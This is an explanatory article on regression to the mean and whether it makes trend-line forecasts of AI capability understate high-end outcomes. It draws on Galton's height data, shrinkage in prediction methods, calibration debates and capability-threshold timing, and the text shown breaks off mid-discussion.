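# Regression to the Mean in Forecasts of AI Capability: Are Predictions at the High End Pulled Toward the Average?

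## What is regression to the mean, and what do capability forecasts extrapolate?

Regression to the mean is the tendency for cases that are extreme on one quantity to be less extreme, on average, on another that is imperfectly correlated with it. For example, the children of very tall parents are usually tall, but on average not quite as tall as their parents. The pattern gave its name to regression, the standard method for fitting a line to data. AI forecasters routinely use this method to fit a line to the results of past models and extend it to models not yet built.

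Regression predictions tend to fall short of the highest outcomes and overshoot the lowest. Because the most dangerous capabilities lie at the high end, it is natural to worry that a fitted trend line will predict their arrival too late. Even a modest error would matter. Suppose the line reaches a dangerous level of some capability in two years. If the true trend is a quarter steeper, the capability arrives after 1.6 years, and whoever is preparing for it loses almost five months.

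Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, that many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on their models' measured capabilities. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards must apply. One threshold at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, depends on the slope of the trend itself. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's July 2026 policy sets this threshold at the point where overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that AI's contribution plausibly explains the speed-up. Applying this rule means comparing two slopes, and an error in either can change the result.

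### Galton's heights

In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton used family records to study how strongly children resemble their parents, tabulating the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put the sexes on one scale, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The population average was 68¼ inches. Children deviated from that average in the same direction as their parents, but only about two thirds as much. A couple with a mid-parent height of 71¼ inches, three inches above average, could therefore expect children of about 70¼ inches, two inches above.

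Galton explained this by ancestry. Children also inherit from grandparents and earlier ancestors, who are average on the whole and so dilute whatever is exceptional in the parents. A more general explanation doesn't depend on ancestors. Some causes of height pass from parents to children, and others, such as childhood nutrition or a lucky combination of genes, do not. The tallest couples in the table mostly had both kinds of cause in their favour, but their children can count on only the first. Senn (2011) writes in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* that the point is "not about genetics but about statistics".

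The general rule is simplest in z-scores. A z-score is the number of standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) by which a case lies above or below the average. If *r* is the correlation between two quantities, the straight-line prediction of one from the other is

predicted z-score of the outcome = *r* × z-score of the input.

Unless the correlation is perfect, *r* lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the predicted z-score is closer to zero than the one it came from. Galton's figures imply a correlation of about 0.47. The slope in inches is higher, at two thirds, because mid-parent heights are averages of two people and so vary less than individual heights, by a factor of √2. A deviation of three inches is therefore more unusual for a couple (a z-score of about 1.7) than for a single person. Multiplying 1.7 by 0.47 gives a predicted z-score of 0.8 for the children, which is two inches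 on the scale of individual heights.

The formula does not depend on which quantity came first in time. Galton also read the same table starting from the children, and found that the mid-parents of unusually tall people deviated from the average only one third as much as those people did. People three inches above average had parents who were, on average, one inch above, because ordinary couples so outnumber extraordinary ones that most very tall people come from fairly ordinary parents. Many of Galton's contemporaries would have inverted two thirds and guessed that the parents deviated one and a half times as much as the child. Using the outcome to predict the input in this way is called reverse regression, and it gives a different line from the usual one, although in z-scores the multiplier is 0.47 in both directions.

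This symmetry rules out any force that pulls children toward the average, since a force acting on the children could hardly have made their parents shorter. Each generation is also as varied as the last, although different families supply the tallest people. Half of the people in Galton's data were within 1.7 inches of the average height. Half of the predicted heights for the different families were within 0.8 inches of the average, and half of the children were within 1.5 inches of their family's prediction. Independent spreads combine by their squares, so the children's overall spread is the square root of 0.8² + 1.5², which is also 1.7 inches.

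### Secrist's mistake

In 1933 the statistician Horace Secrist published *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*, a large study that seemed to show firms becoming more alike. Secrist grouped firms by their results in the first year of the data and found that the group averages drew together over time. The economist and statistician Harold Hotelling objected in a review that year that the averages would have spread apart if Secrist had grouped the same firms by their results in the last year (quoted in Friedman, 1992, *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*). Hotelling wrote that the real test of convergence is whether the variance among individual firms shrinks.

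Hotelling (1934) then conceded that a careful enough reader would not take the book to claim that firms were becoming mediocre, but called its thesis, correctly read, "essentially trivial" and compared the study to proving the multiplication table by arranging elephants in rows and columns. If firms vary as much as ever and the correlation between one year and the next is *r*, arithmetic alone reduces the variance of the group averages to *r*² times its earlier value, or 64 percent when the correlation is 0.8.

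Friedman found distinguished economists still making this mistake in the early 1990s. Their chart showed that countries with low productivity in 1950 grew faster up to 1979. When Friedman arranged the countries by their 1979 level instead, Japan and the United States still fitted the pattern, but the remaining countries showed essentially no relationship. The falling variation among countries proved that convergence had occurred, but the original chart was poor evidence for it.

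Senn simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 untreated people on two occasions and picked out the 285 with high readings on the first. Their average was more than two points lower on the second occasion, although the population as a whole had not changed. Similarly, anyone who ranks AI models by one test and then looks at a second, imperfectly correlated test should expect the leaders to stand out less on the second, even though none of them has become worse.

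### Lines, scatter and extrapolation

Modern regression is a general tool for prediction, not only for studying extremes. The most common version, least squares, fits the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the data points. These distances are called residuals, and residual scatter is the spread of actual outcomes around the line. R² is the share of the variance in the outcome that the regression accounts for. With a single input, R² is the square of the correlation, so mid-parent height accounted for about 22 percent of the variance in children's heights in Galton's data.

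AI measurements are often more strongly correlated with one another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a general capability score to predict the logarithm of the task length that models could handle, and obtained an R² of 0.85. They obtained 0.97 using a single mathematics test, but only about ten models had results on both measures, and they warn that a high R² is easy to get with few data points.

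Extrapolation is prediction for input values outside the range of the data used to fit the curve. For example, the strongest model in the data Kwa and colleagues collected could handle software tasks that take a skilled person about 110 minutes. They extended the trend to tasks that take a month of work (167 hours), which is about ninety times as long. R² measures only how well a line fits the existing data, so it does not show whether the trend will continue that far.

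AI trends also differ from the heights Galton studied in having no settled average. The mean of a set of AI results depends on which models the forecaster included, and it rises as developers release better ones. Senn notes that people have also grown taller since Galton's day, and that this change is in addition to regression to the mean.

### What forecasters extend

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links training compute (the total amount of calculation used to train a model), model size or data to the model's loss or performance. For a language model, loss measures how badly it predicts the next word in text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces these laws to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, and describes a smooth power-law improvement as developers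 increase model size, data and compute in the right proportions. For compute alone, a common form is

L = E + a/C^α

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, partly because no one can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The constant a sets the size of the part that compute can remove, and the exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11 percent of the loss above E. Once a laboratory has an estimate of E, the logarithm of L − E falls in a straight line against the logarithm of C, so it can fit the line to small training runs and read off the loss of a much larger one.

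Loss has no direct meaning for a user or a regulator, so forecasters also plot benchmark scores against compute or release date. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, usually on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Ho and colleagues describe the typical path of scores as roughly S-shaped: flat while the benchmark is too hard, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. Scores on the flat stretches hide real differences between models. GPT-2 was substantially more capable than its predecessor GPT, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A straight line drawn through the steep part soon predicts impossible scores above 100 percent.

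Summary measures are an attempt to get around that ceiling. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has people and models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The model therefore has an even chance of success when t equals h, so h is its 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues then regressed the logarithm of h on release date for frontier models, those among the most capable when released. A straight line on that scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR's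 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work on its own. METR said in a May 2026 notice on the same page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. Its update that November added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

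A capability index is a single score for a model estimated from many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers, and assumes that

expected score = σ(s(c − d))

where c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and s the steepness with which scores rise as capability grows. A fitting procedure estimates all three together from the whole table of results. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but a model with an index of 150 should score 59 percent on the first and 72 percent on the second, because ARC-AGI is steeper. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch AI notes that the scale has no maximum. A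 forecaster can extend a line of index scores against release date as far as desired.

### Five effects to keep apart

Forecasts at the high end of such a line can be wrong for several reasons that are easy to confuse. Outcome-conditional shrinkage means that, among cases with the same true outcome, regression predictions are on average closer to the mean than that outcome is (in the simplest case, only R² times as far from it). Attenuation occurs when random error in the input variable, such as error in estimates of a model's training compute, flattens the fitted slope. Scores for the strongest models can be too low if a test has too few hard tasks to measure their ability, or too high if part of the top model's lead is luck. The choice of curve matters because a curve with a ceiling levels off while an exponential keeps rising, even when both fit past data about equally well. Finally, people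 who forecast by judgment may avoid extreme numbers, and they would do so even if every fitted line were perfect.

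## Why do regression predictions understate the highest outcomes?

Galton's height data show outcome-conditional shrinkage. People three inches above average had parents who averaged only one inch above, so the regression line would have predicted their own heights to average two thirds of an inch above. The product of the two slopes, one third and two thirds, is about 0.22, which is the R² of Galton's data.

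The biostatisticians Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the general rule for least squares with any number of inputs. The steps are easiest to follow with one input, x. Let m be its mean and μ the mean of the outcome, y. The least-squares prediction is

prediction = μ + b(x − m), where b = Cov(x, y) / Var(x).

The covariance, Cov(x, y), measures how far the two quantities vary together. Now take all the cases with the same true outcome y and average their predictions. Only x differs among these cases, so

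average prediction given y = μ + b(average x given y − m).

The average x in this group comes from the reverse regression, of input on outcome:

average x given y − m = [Cov(x, y) / Var(y)] × (y − μ).

Substituting this into the line above leaves y − μ multiplied by Cov(x, y)² / [Var(x) Var(y)], which is the squared correlation, or R². Hence

average prediction given y = μ + R²(y − μ)

and the average shortfall is (1 − R²)(y − μ). It is positive for outcomes above the mean and negative for those below, so predictions overshoot the lowest outcomes by the same rule. The result is exact when the reverse relationship is a straight line, as it is for normally distributed data. Otherwise R² is the slope of the best straight line through a plot of predictions against outcomes. The derivation assumes no measurement error in x, which is a separate cause of flattening.

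### Two averages that seem to conflict

Least squares predictions are also unbiased if the true relationship is a straight line, meaning that among cases with the same inputs they are neither too high nor too low on average. Lee and Chen's result is consistent with this, as an example shows.

Suppose scores on a test have a mean of 50, and a regression predicts them with an R² of 0.8. Among cases that score 90, the average prediction is 50 + 0.8 × (90 − 50) = 82, which is eight points too low, even though cases with a prediction of 82 do score 82 on average.

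| Group of cases | Average prediction | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome of 90 | 82 | 90 |
| Prediction of 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Prediction of 90 | 90 | 90 |
| True outcome of 10 | 18 | 10 |

Both statements are true because they describe different groups. Scores for cases predicted at 82 scatter around 82 with a standard deviation of about nine points. Some of these cases score 90 and others 74, and their good and bad luck cancels out. Choosing cases because they scored 90 selects for good luck. If predictions and luck are both normally distributed, a case that scored 90 is about seven times as likely to have had a prediction of 82 and eight points of good luck as a prediction of 98 and eight points of bad luck, because predictions of 98 are much rarer.

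The shortfall depends heavily on R². For the same true score of 90, it would be 20 points at an R² of 0.5 and 1.2 points at 0.97.

### Why minimizing squared error leads to shrinkage

Imagine a method without this shortfall. Among cases that truly score 90 its predictions average 90, and likewise at every other level, but they scatter around the truth with a variance of 100. Now multiply each prediction's distance from the mean by some factor k. The mean squared error becomes

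(1 − k)² × 400 + k² × 100,

where 400 is the variance of the outcomes. The first term is the cost of pulling predictions toward the mean, and the second is what remains of the scatter. With k = 1 the total is 100. With k = 0.8 it is 16 + 64 = 80, the lowest possible value. Giving up some accuracy at the extremes more than pays for itself, because shrinking the predictions also shrinks their random errors.

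Lee and Chen (2024), in *Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Correction*, had already proved a general version of this. If predictions start without the shortfall, shrinking them by any amount up to a certain limit (40 percent in the example) lowers the mean squared error. A method that minimizes squared error will therefore shrink its predictions, even if it wasn't designed to.

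A better algorithm cannot avoid the trade-off entirely. If the outcomes for a given prediction match it on average, then outcomes equal predictions plus some error, so outcomes must vary more than predictions. If the predictions for a given outcome match it on average, the same reasoning shows that predictions must vary more than outcomes. Both conditions can hold only if there is no error. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) uses this contradiction to show that the average of a Bayesian's updated beliefs is always biased, in that it fails the second condition, when there is statistical error. *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation* (Noorbaloochi and Meeden, 2015) reaches the same conclusion by showing that an estimator with both properties has an expected squared error of zero.

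### How much do different methods shrink?

Modern prediction methods often add further shrinkage. Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and kernel ridge regression fits a smooth curve under a similar penalty. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

Lee and Chen (2024) compared these methods on artificial data with ten inputs. They trained each method on 100 cases, tested it on another 100, and repeated this 100 times. One set of outcomes depended linearly on the inputs, and the others followed two standard curved test functions. To measure shrinkage, they regressed predictions on true outcomes and recorded how far the slope fell below 1. They also recorded the average error for cases in the top quarter of outcomes. The table gives their results on low-noise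 test data for the linear relationship and the more strongly curved test function.

| Method | Slope shortfall, linear | Top-quarter error, linear | Slope shortfall, curved | Top-quarter error, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge | 0.11 | −0.23 | 0.34 | −2.08 |
| Lasso | 0.19 | −0.40 | 0.42 | −2.59 |
| Neural network | 0.18 | −0.37 | 0.06 | −0.30 |
| XGBoost | 0.57 | −1.19 | 0.27 | −1.77 |
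| Random forest | 0.66 | −1.36 | 0.51 | −3.12 |

(The linear and curved outcomes have different scales, so the errors are comparable only within a column.)

Every method underpredicted the top quarter of outcomes. On the linear data, the random forest's predictions rose by only about a third of a point for each extra point of true outcome. XGBoost did little better, although its slope on the training data fell only 0.01 short of perfect. A forecaster who checked only the fit to past data would have missed the problem.

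But flexible methods do not always shrink predictions more. On the curved data, XGBoost shrank them less than lasso, which can fit only straight lines, and the neural network hardly shrank them at all. More noise also increased shrinkage, raising kernel ridge's slope shortfall on linear data from 0.11 to 0.30. Some shrinkage comes from scatter that no method could have predicted, and some comes from a poor match between the method and the data, which a better method or more data could reduce.

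### When predictions stand in for outcomes

Researchers notice the problem most when they use predictions in place of measured values. In brain-age studies, they train a model to predict people's ages from brain scans, then subtract each person's actual age from the prediction. They take a positive gap to mean that the brain has aged faster than usual. But the predictions shrink toward the average age, so old people's brains look too young and young people's brains look too old, whatever their health.

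Lee and Chen measured this on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, using people aged 45 to 82. They trained each method on 500 people and tested it on 500 others. Kernel ridge, lasso, random forest and XGBoost all underestimated the ages of the oldest quarter by 6.3 to 6.7 years on average, and overestimated the ages of the youngest quarter by 6.5 to 7.6 years. In a smaller American dataset, with ages from 36 to 90, the errors for the oldest quarter ranged from 7.1 to 8.7 years. Unless researchers correct for this bias, any disease that mostly affects old people could appear to be associated with younger-looking brains.

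Shrinkage can also distort estimates of a policy's effect. Lee and Chen (2026) show that if a treatment is related to the predictions only through the true outcome, replacing outcomes with least-squares predictions multiplies the estimated effect by R². With an R² of 0.8, a treatment that adds ten points would seem to add eight.

*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) studied this in maps of African poverty. Household surveys are expensive, so researchers train neural networks to predict wealth from satellite images and use the predictions where no survey exists. The team had survey results for about 69,000 clusters of 20 to 30 households, with wealth scored from 0 to 100. Their models reached an R² of 0.74 to 0.76 on new places, but predictions rose by only 0.79 points for each point of actual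 wealth.

The first test of the consequences was a simulation with 51 different true treatment effects and a prediction model whose R² averaged about 0.5. Estimates from the raw predictions rose by only 0.535 for each unit of true effect, so they understated the effects by nearly half.

The damage was much smaller with real aid projects. Pettersson and colleagues compared villages in districts that had received World Bank or Chinese aid with villages elsewhere, once using surveyed wealth and once using predicted wealth. The raw predictions scored 0.958 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, although a slope of 0.79 would have suggested a loss of about a fifth. Some groups differed in wealth by more than 20 points, probably because richer or more urban districts attracted certain projects, and satellite images show such differences well.

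So the loss depends on what the prediction errors are related to. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), which uses satellite images to estimate trade through ports, simulates a case where the prediction error does not change with the treatment. Across the five true effects simulated, the largest bias was 0.0017 log points, or less than 0.2 percent. The estimates were much less precise, though, with a standard deviation 2.8 times as large as with perfectly measured outcomes.

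If an aid programme makes families ten points richer in ways that barely show from above, such as savings or better food, the predictions will miss much of the gain. They will capture all of it if the gain appears in roofs and roads in the usual proportion.

### Undoing the shrinkage

The simplest correction is to stretch the predictions after fitting the model. Researchers regress predictions on true outcomes in data where both are known, then subtract the line's intercept from each new prediction and divide by its slope. *Regional brain aging signatures predict mortality through neurovascular immune mechanisms* uses this correction for brain age. In the test-score example, it turns a prediction of 82 into 90.

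Another common correction uses each person's actual age, which can make a model look better than it is. *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* reports that such a correction cut the average error from 1.55 to 1.41 years among 179 people. But if the scans contained no information about age, the model would predict the average age for everyone, and the correction would then return each person's exact age, because the formula includes it. Lee and Chen (2024) raise the same objection. A forecaster could not use such a correction because the outcome is still unknown.

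Outcome-calibrated regression, which Lee and Chen introduced in 2026, builds the correction into the fit. It minimizes squared error among only those lines whose predictions have the right mean and rise one for one with the true outcomes. For ordinary linear regression, this amounts to dividing each prediction's distance from the mean by R². It also raises the mean squared error by a factor of about 1/R², from 80 to 100 in the test-score example.

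When the data are noisy, calibration can make predictions worse than ignoring the inputs and predicting the mean. In one of Lee and Chen's simulations, with two inputs and 200 cases, ordinary least squares had a slope of 0.67 between predictions and outcomes, and calibration raised the mean squared error from 0.247 to 0.374. When they doubled the standard deviation of the noise, the slope fell to 0.34 and calibration raised the error from 0.978 to 2.956. The variance of the outcomes was 1.5, so predicting the mean for every case would have had about half the calibrated method's error. In general, predicting the mean has a lower error than the calibrated method whenever R² is below one half.

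Brain-age prediction involves a similar trade-off. When Lee and Chen constrained kernel ridge regression so that its errors averaged zero both above and below the mean age, the average error for the oldest quarter of the UK Biobank sample shrank from −6.3 years to +0.3, but the typical error for an individual (root mean squared error) grew from 6.1 to 10.8 years.

Pettersson and colleagues adapted a formula from 1956, known as Tweedie's formula, that adjusts each prediction according to how common similar predictions are. The adjustment is

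error variance × slope of the log density of predictions,

where the density measures how common predictions are near a given value. The correction moves a prediction by this amount away from the crowd. In the test-score example the error variance is 80, and at 82 the log density falls by 0.1 per point, so the prediction moves up by eight points to 90. (The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, which would pull predictions further inward. Its results make sense only if the correction pushes them outward.)

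For bell-shaped data, this adjustment is the same as dividing by R². If the data are lopsided, the adjustment can vary across the range, whereas a linear stretch applies the same factor everywhere. The method assumes normally distributed errors with equal variance throughout the range.

In the simulation, Tweedie's correction raised the slope between estimated and true effects from 0.535 to 0.995, although a simple linear stretch did almost as well at 1.008. For the real aid projects, Tweedie's correction raised the agreement score from 0.958 to 0.998. Correction adds scatter to individual predictions, but most of it cancels out in averages over many places. When Pettersson and colleagues averaged wealth by district, the correction reduced the typical error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. They also retrained the model with a penalty on errors within each fifth of the wealth distribution, which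 gave a slope of 0.99 for individual places but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70.

### Is the shortfall really a bias?

A statistician could object that these predictions need no correction. A forecaster who predicts 82 does not know whether the case will turn out lucky. Such cases average 82, so raising the prediction to 90 would make it eight points too high on average. On this view, shrinkage is the correct response to uncertainty, and the shortfall appears only because someone has selected the cases after seeing the results.

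*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only on cases with high outcomes can be badly misleading. In its simulation, only a third of the variance in outcomes was predictable. One forecaster made the best possible forecasts from the available information, and a second added 2.5 standard deviations to each of them. Over all cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the second's was 6.96. Among the highest 5 percent of outcomes, however, the second forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. When cases were grouped by outcome, even the best possible forecasts averaged only a third of the true outcome.

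The public often judges forecasters this way. Lerch and colleagues mention the Italian seismologists who stood trial for not warning of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted them of manslaughter in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them three years later. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after disasters have an incentive to exaggerate, because they face no penalty for false alarms. Both papers recommend grouping forecasts by predicted value and comparing each group's prediction with its average outcome, a test that the predictions of 82 pass.

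The objection holds when someone has the inputs, does not yet know the outcome and wants the best single estimate, as when forecasting for a known date. Stretching the prediction away from the average would only add error. If underestimates are more harmful than overestimates, it is better to plan for the upper part of the range than to raise the central estimate.

The objection fails when predictions replace outcomes in a later analysis. Even if the individual predictions are good, a brain-age gap that falls with age is misleading, and so is an estimate that halves an aid programme's effect. In these cases the researcher cares about differences between groups and can often accept noisier individual values.

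Regression predictions also understate the number of extreme cases, because predictions vary less than outcomes. In the test-score example, if scores are normally distributed, about 2.3 percent of them are above 90, but only 1.3 percent of predictions are. Stretching the predictions by 1/R² raises that share to 3.7 percent, which is too high. Adding the residual scatter back to the unstretched predictions gives the right share, because a prediction of 82 then counts as a roughly one-in-five chance of a score above 90.

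## Does that understatement apply to a forecast for a known date or compute level?

The understatement does not apply as long as the fitted curve is right. Someone forecasting next year's scores, or the result of a planned training run, already knows the date or compute level and is predicting the outcome. The shortfall that Lee and Chen derived appears among cases with the same outcome, and nobody can group future models by outcome before the outcomes are known.

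Suppose capability on some index rises by 10 points a year, starting from zero, and individual models scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 5 points. A forecaster has scores for 20 models released at even intervals between year 0 and year 4, and those scores average 20. Extending the trend line to year 6 gives a forecast of 60, which is three times the average and almost certainly higher than any score in the data.

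Distance does not bias this forecast, because the fitted slope is

fitted slope = 10 + Σ(xᵢ − 2)eᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − 2)²

where xᵢ is a model's release date and eᵢ is its distance above or below the true trend. If these distances average zero at every date, so does the whole second term, and the slope is right on average. The height of the line at year 2, the middle of the data, is right on average too. Every other point on the line follows from those two quantities.

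The forecast becomes less precise the further the forecaster extends the line, because an error in the slope has a larger effect. The standard deviation of the forecast error grows from 5 points to 6.4 at year 6 and 9.3 at year 10, but the forecast is as likely to be too high as too low.

Suppose a model released in year 6 scores 70. The forecast for every model that year was 60, so it was 10 points too low for this one, which is two standard deviations above the trend. About one model in 44 will score at least 70, and just as many will score 50 or less. For these outliers, the forecast is pulled toward the trend line at year 6, not toward the historical average of 20.

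### Why the R² formula does not carry over

Lee and Chen's formula describes a population in which the input and the outcome both vary, each with its own mean and variance. A model from year 6 does not belong to the population of models from years 0 to 4. The Wikipedia article *Regression analysis* describes a similar distinction from the early twentieth century. Yule and Pearson assumed that inputs and outcomes jointly followed a normal distribution, while R. A. Fisher, in 1922 and 1925, assumed a normal distribution only for the outcome at a given input. A forecast for a known date needs no assumption about how dates vary.

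Someone who applied the formula anyway might assume that the forecast of 60 had shrunk toward the mean of 20, and try to correct it by dividing its distance from the mean by R². The table shows the results for data from different years, assuming in each case that the forecaster has found the true line.

| Years of data | Average score | R² | Forecast for year 6 | Forecast after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
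| 0 to 5 | 25 | 0.89 | 60 | 64 |
| 0 to 4 | 20 | 0.84 | 60 | 67.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 30 | 0.57 | 60 | 82.5 |

Models in year 6 will average 60 regardless of which years the forecaster studied. The stretched forecasts are all too high, and they differ because the mean and R² depend on the choice of data. The formula gives the correct average prediction if the population consists only of models from year 6. Their mean is 60, and because they share a date, the date explains none of their variance. R² is therefore zero, so the formula puts the average prediction at 60 for every outcome.

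Shrinkage affects models that score high for their date, and someone worried about dangerous capabilities is not necessarily selecting such models. A score of 100 is high compared with the data, but it would be exactly on trend in year 10, and the forecast for that year would be right on average.

A forecaster interested in such models can predict their scores directly. In the example, 5 percent of models in year 6 should score above about 68, even if the line is exactly right. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) does this for real models by estimating a high percentile of benchmark scores at each level of training compute. The data cover six benchmarks and about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. When the researchers fitted these percentile boundaries to earlier generations and checked them against later releases, the share of models below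 the boundary was within 2 percent of the intended share on four of the six benchmarks.

### When does the trend reach a given level?

Safety planning often fixes a level of capability and asks for the date. If the level is 100, the forecaster can read the usual line backwards and get year 10. The other option is reverse regression, which fits release date as a function of score. Its line passes through the average date and the average score, and each extra point of capability adds R²/10, or about 0.084, of a year:

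date = 2 + 0.084 × (100 − 20) = 8.7.

The two answers are related by a simple rule:

reverse date = R² × date from the usual line + (1 − R²) × average date in the data.

With an R² of 0.84, reverse regression moves the predicted date 16 percent of the way from year 10 back to year 2. Shrinkage therefore makes the threshold look nearer, whereas someone who feared that regression to the mean hides danger would expect it to look further away. On a chart with dates along the bottom, the reverse line rises 11.9 points a year and reaches 67.5 in year 6. This matches the stretched forecast in the table because dividing the usual line's slope by R² gives the slope of the reverse line.

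Reverse regression is meant to estimate the average release date of models with a given score. But no group of models in the data can have an average date later than year 4, so the estimate of year 8.7 comes from extending the line well beyond the data. If the trend continues and developers keep releasing models at a steady rate, models that score 100 will be released in equal numbers shortly before and shortly after year 10, so their average release date will be year 10.

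The first model to score 100 will probably arrive slightly earlier, since it is likely to be an outlier. How much earlier depends on the scatter in scores and the number of models. With five models a year, there is an even chance that one reaches 100 by about year 9.9, and with fifty a year, by about year 9.2.

### The calibration debate

Statisticians have long argued over the same choice in the calibration of measuring instruments. Parker, Vining and colleagues, in *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, give an example from NASA's research aircraft. In the laboratory, engineers set a part to precisely known angles and record the electrical signal from its sensor. In flight they have only the signal and need to work out the angle. The classical method, which goes back to Eisenhart (1939), in *The Interpretation of Certain Regression Methods*, is to regress the signal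 on the angle, because the signal contains the error, and then read the line backwards. (Reverse regression is usually known as "inverse" calibration, although Parker and colleagues use "inverse" for the classical method.)

In 1967 R. G. Krutchkoff compared the methods by simulation and recommended reverse regression, which had the lower mean squared error. Williams objected in 1969 that the classical method divides by the fitted slope. If errors are normally distributed, this slope has a tiny chance of being almost zero, which makes the method's mean squared error infinite in theory. Williams concluded that mean squared error was the wrong test. Parker and colleagues consider the problem irrelevant in practice, because the slope for a reasonably precise instrument is about 100 standard deviations from zero. The slope in the capability example is about ten standard deviations from zero.

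Other critics disputed the result itself. According to Parker and colleagues, Berkson and Halperin showed that, with large samples, reverse regression has the lower error only in a small interval around the average input. *On the Choice of Regression in Linear Calibration* (1970) found that Krutchkoff's conclusion holds only for small samples. By then, Krutchkoff had published a second paper, which favoured the classical method for extrapolating beyond the range of the data with large samples.

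Parker and colleagues derive approximate formulas for the bias of each method. For an input x, they are

classical bias ≈ (x − x̄)σ² / (β²S)

reverse bias ≈ −(x − x̄) / [1 + β²S / ((n − 1)σ²)]

where x̄ is the average input, σ the residual scatter, β the true slope, n the number of data points and S the sum of squared distances of the inputs from x̄. For the threshold of 100, the classical date is about four weeks too late on average, and the reverse date is 1.2 years too early. With 200 models from the same four years, the classical bias would fall to about three days, but the reverse bias would hardly change. Random error affects both methods. With 20 models, the typical total error would be about 0.8 years for the classical method and 1.3 for reverse regression.

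Reverse regression does better inside the range of the data, where Parker and colleagues ran all their simulations. In one simulation, the inputs ran from −1 to 1, with ten readings at each end, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. Reverse regression gave prediction intervals about 11 percent narrower than the classical method's, but its estimates at the two ends were off by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.015 or less for the classical method.

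Chemists have also defended reverse regression. Centner, Massart and de Jong (1998) supported it in *Inverse calibration predicts better than classical calibration* with a theoretical proof, simulations and two practical examples, and found its advantage grew as measurements became less precise. Jensen and Ramirez (2013) still described the debate as unresolved.

Much of the disagreement is about which unknown inputs are plausible. Hoadley showed in 1970 that reverse regression gives the best estimate for someone who believes the unknown input is probably close to the average in the calibration data. That belief is often reasonable for a chemist testing routine samples, and it would also be reasonable for someone dating a model known to come from years 0 to 4. If the model scored 40, the usual line gives year 4 and reverse regression gives year 3.7, which is closer to 3.6, the true average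 for models from those years with that score.

The belief is false for a threshold that no model has reached. Such a threshold cannot have been crossed around year 2, so a forecaster has no reason to pull its predicted date toward that year. The classical method is better for extrapolation.

Greenwell and Schubert Kabban (2014), in *investr*, describe a closely related problem that statisticians call regulation, which is finding the input at which the average outcome reaches a chosen level. From the weights of 14 crystals grown for different times, they estimate that the average weight reaches 8 grams after 15.9 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 14.7 to 17.2 hours. The same calculation for the capability example gives an interval from about year 8.6 to year 12.1. The interval extends further on the late side because overestimating the slope makes the crossing earlier by less than underestimating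 it by the same amount makes it later. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban warn that the interval may be infinite when the data barely establish a slope.

### Gains from one model to the next

Regression to the mean matters when a forecast starts from a recent result instead of a fitted line. Suppose the best model of year 4 scored 50, which is 10 points above the trend. Adding 20 points for two years of progress gives 70 for year 6, which is 10 points too high if the model's lead was luck. If the lead came from a lasting advantage, such as better training data, later models from the same developer may keep some of it. Ignoring regression to the mean makes this kind of forecast too high, so this error cannot explain why forecasts would miss dangerous capabilities.

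Luck also distorts gains on individual tasks. In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Alyssa Vance used published results for three language models, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, to examine whether performance would keep improving quickly on tasks where it had recently done so. Gopher came in several sizes, so Vance could compare each task's gain from a small version to one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) with its gain from that version to the full 280-billion-parameter model.

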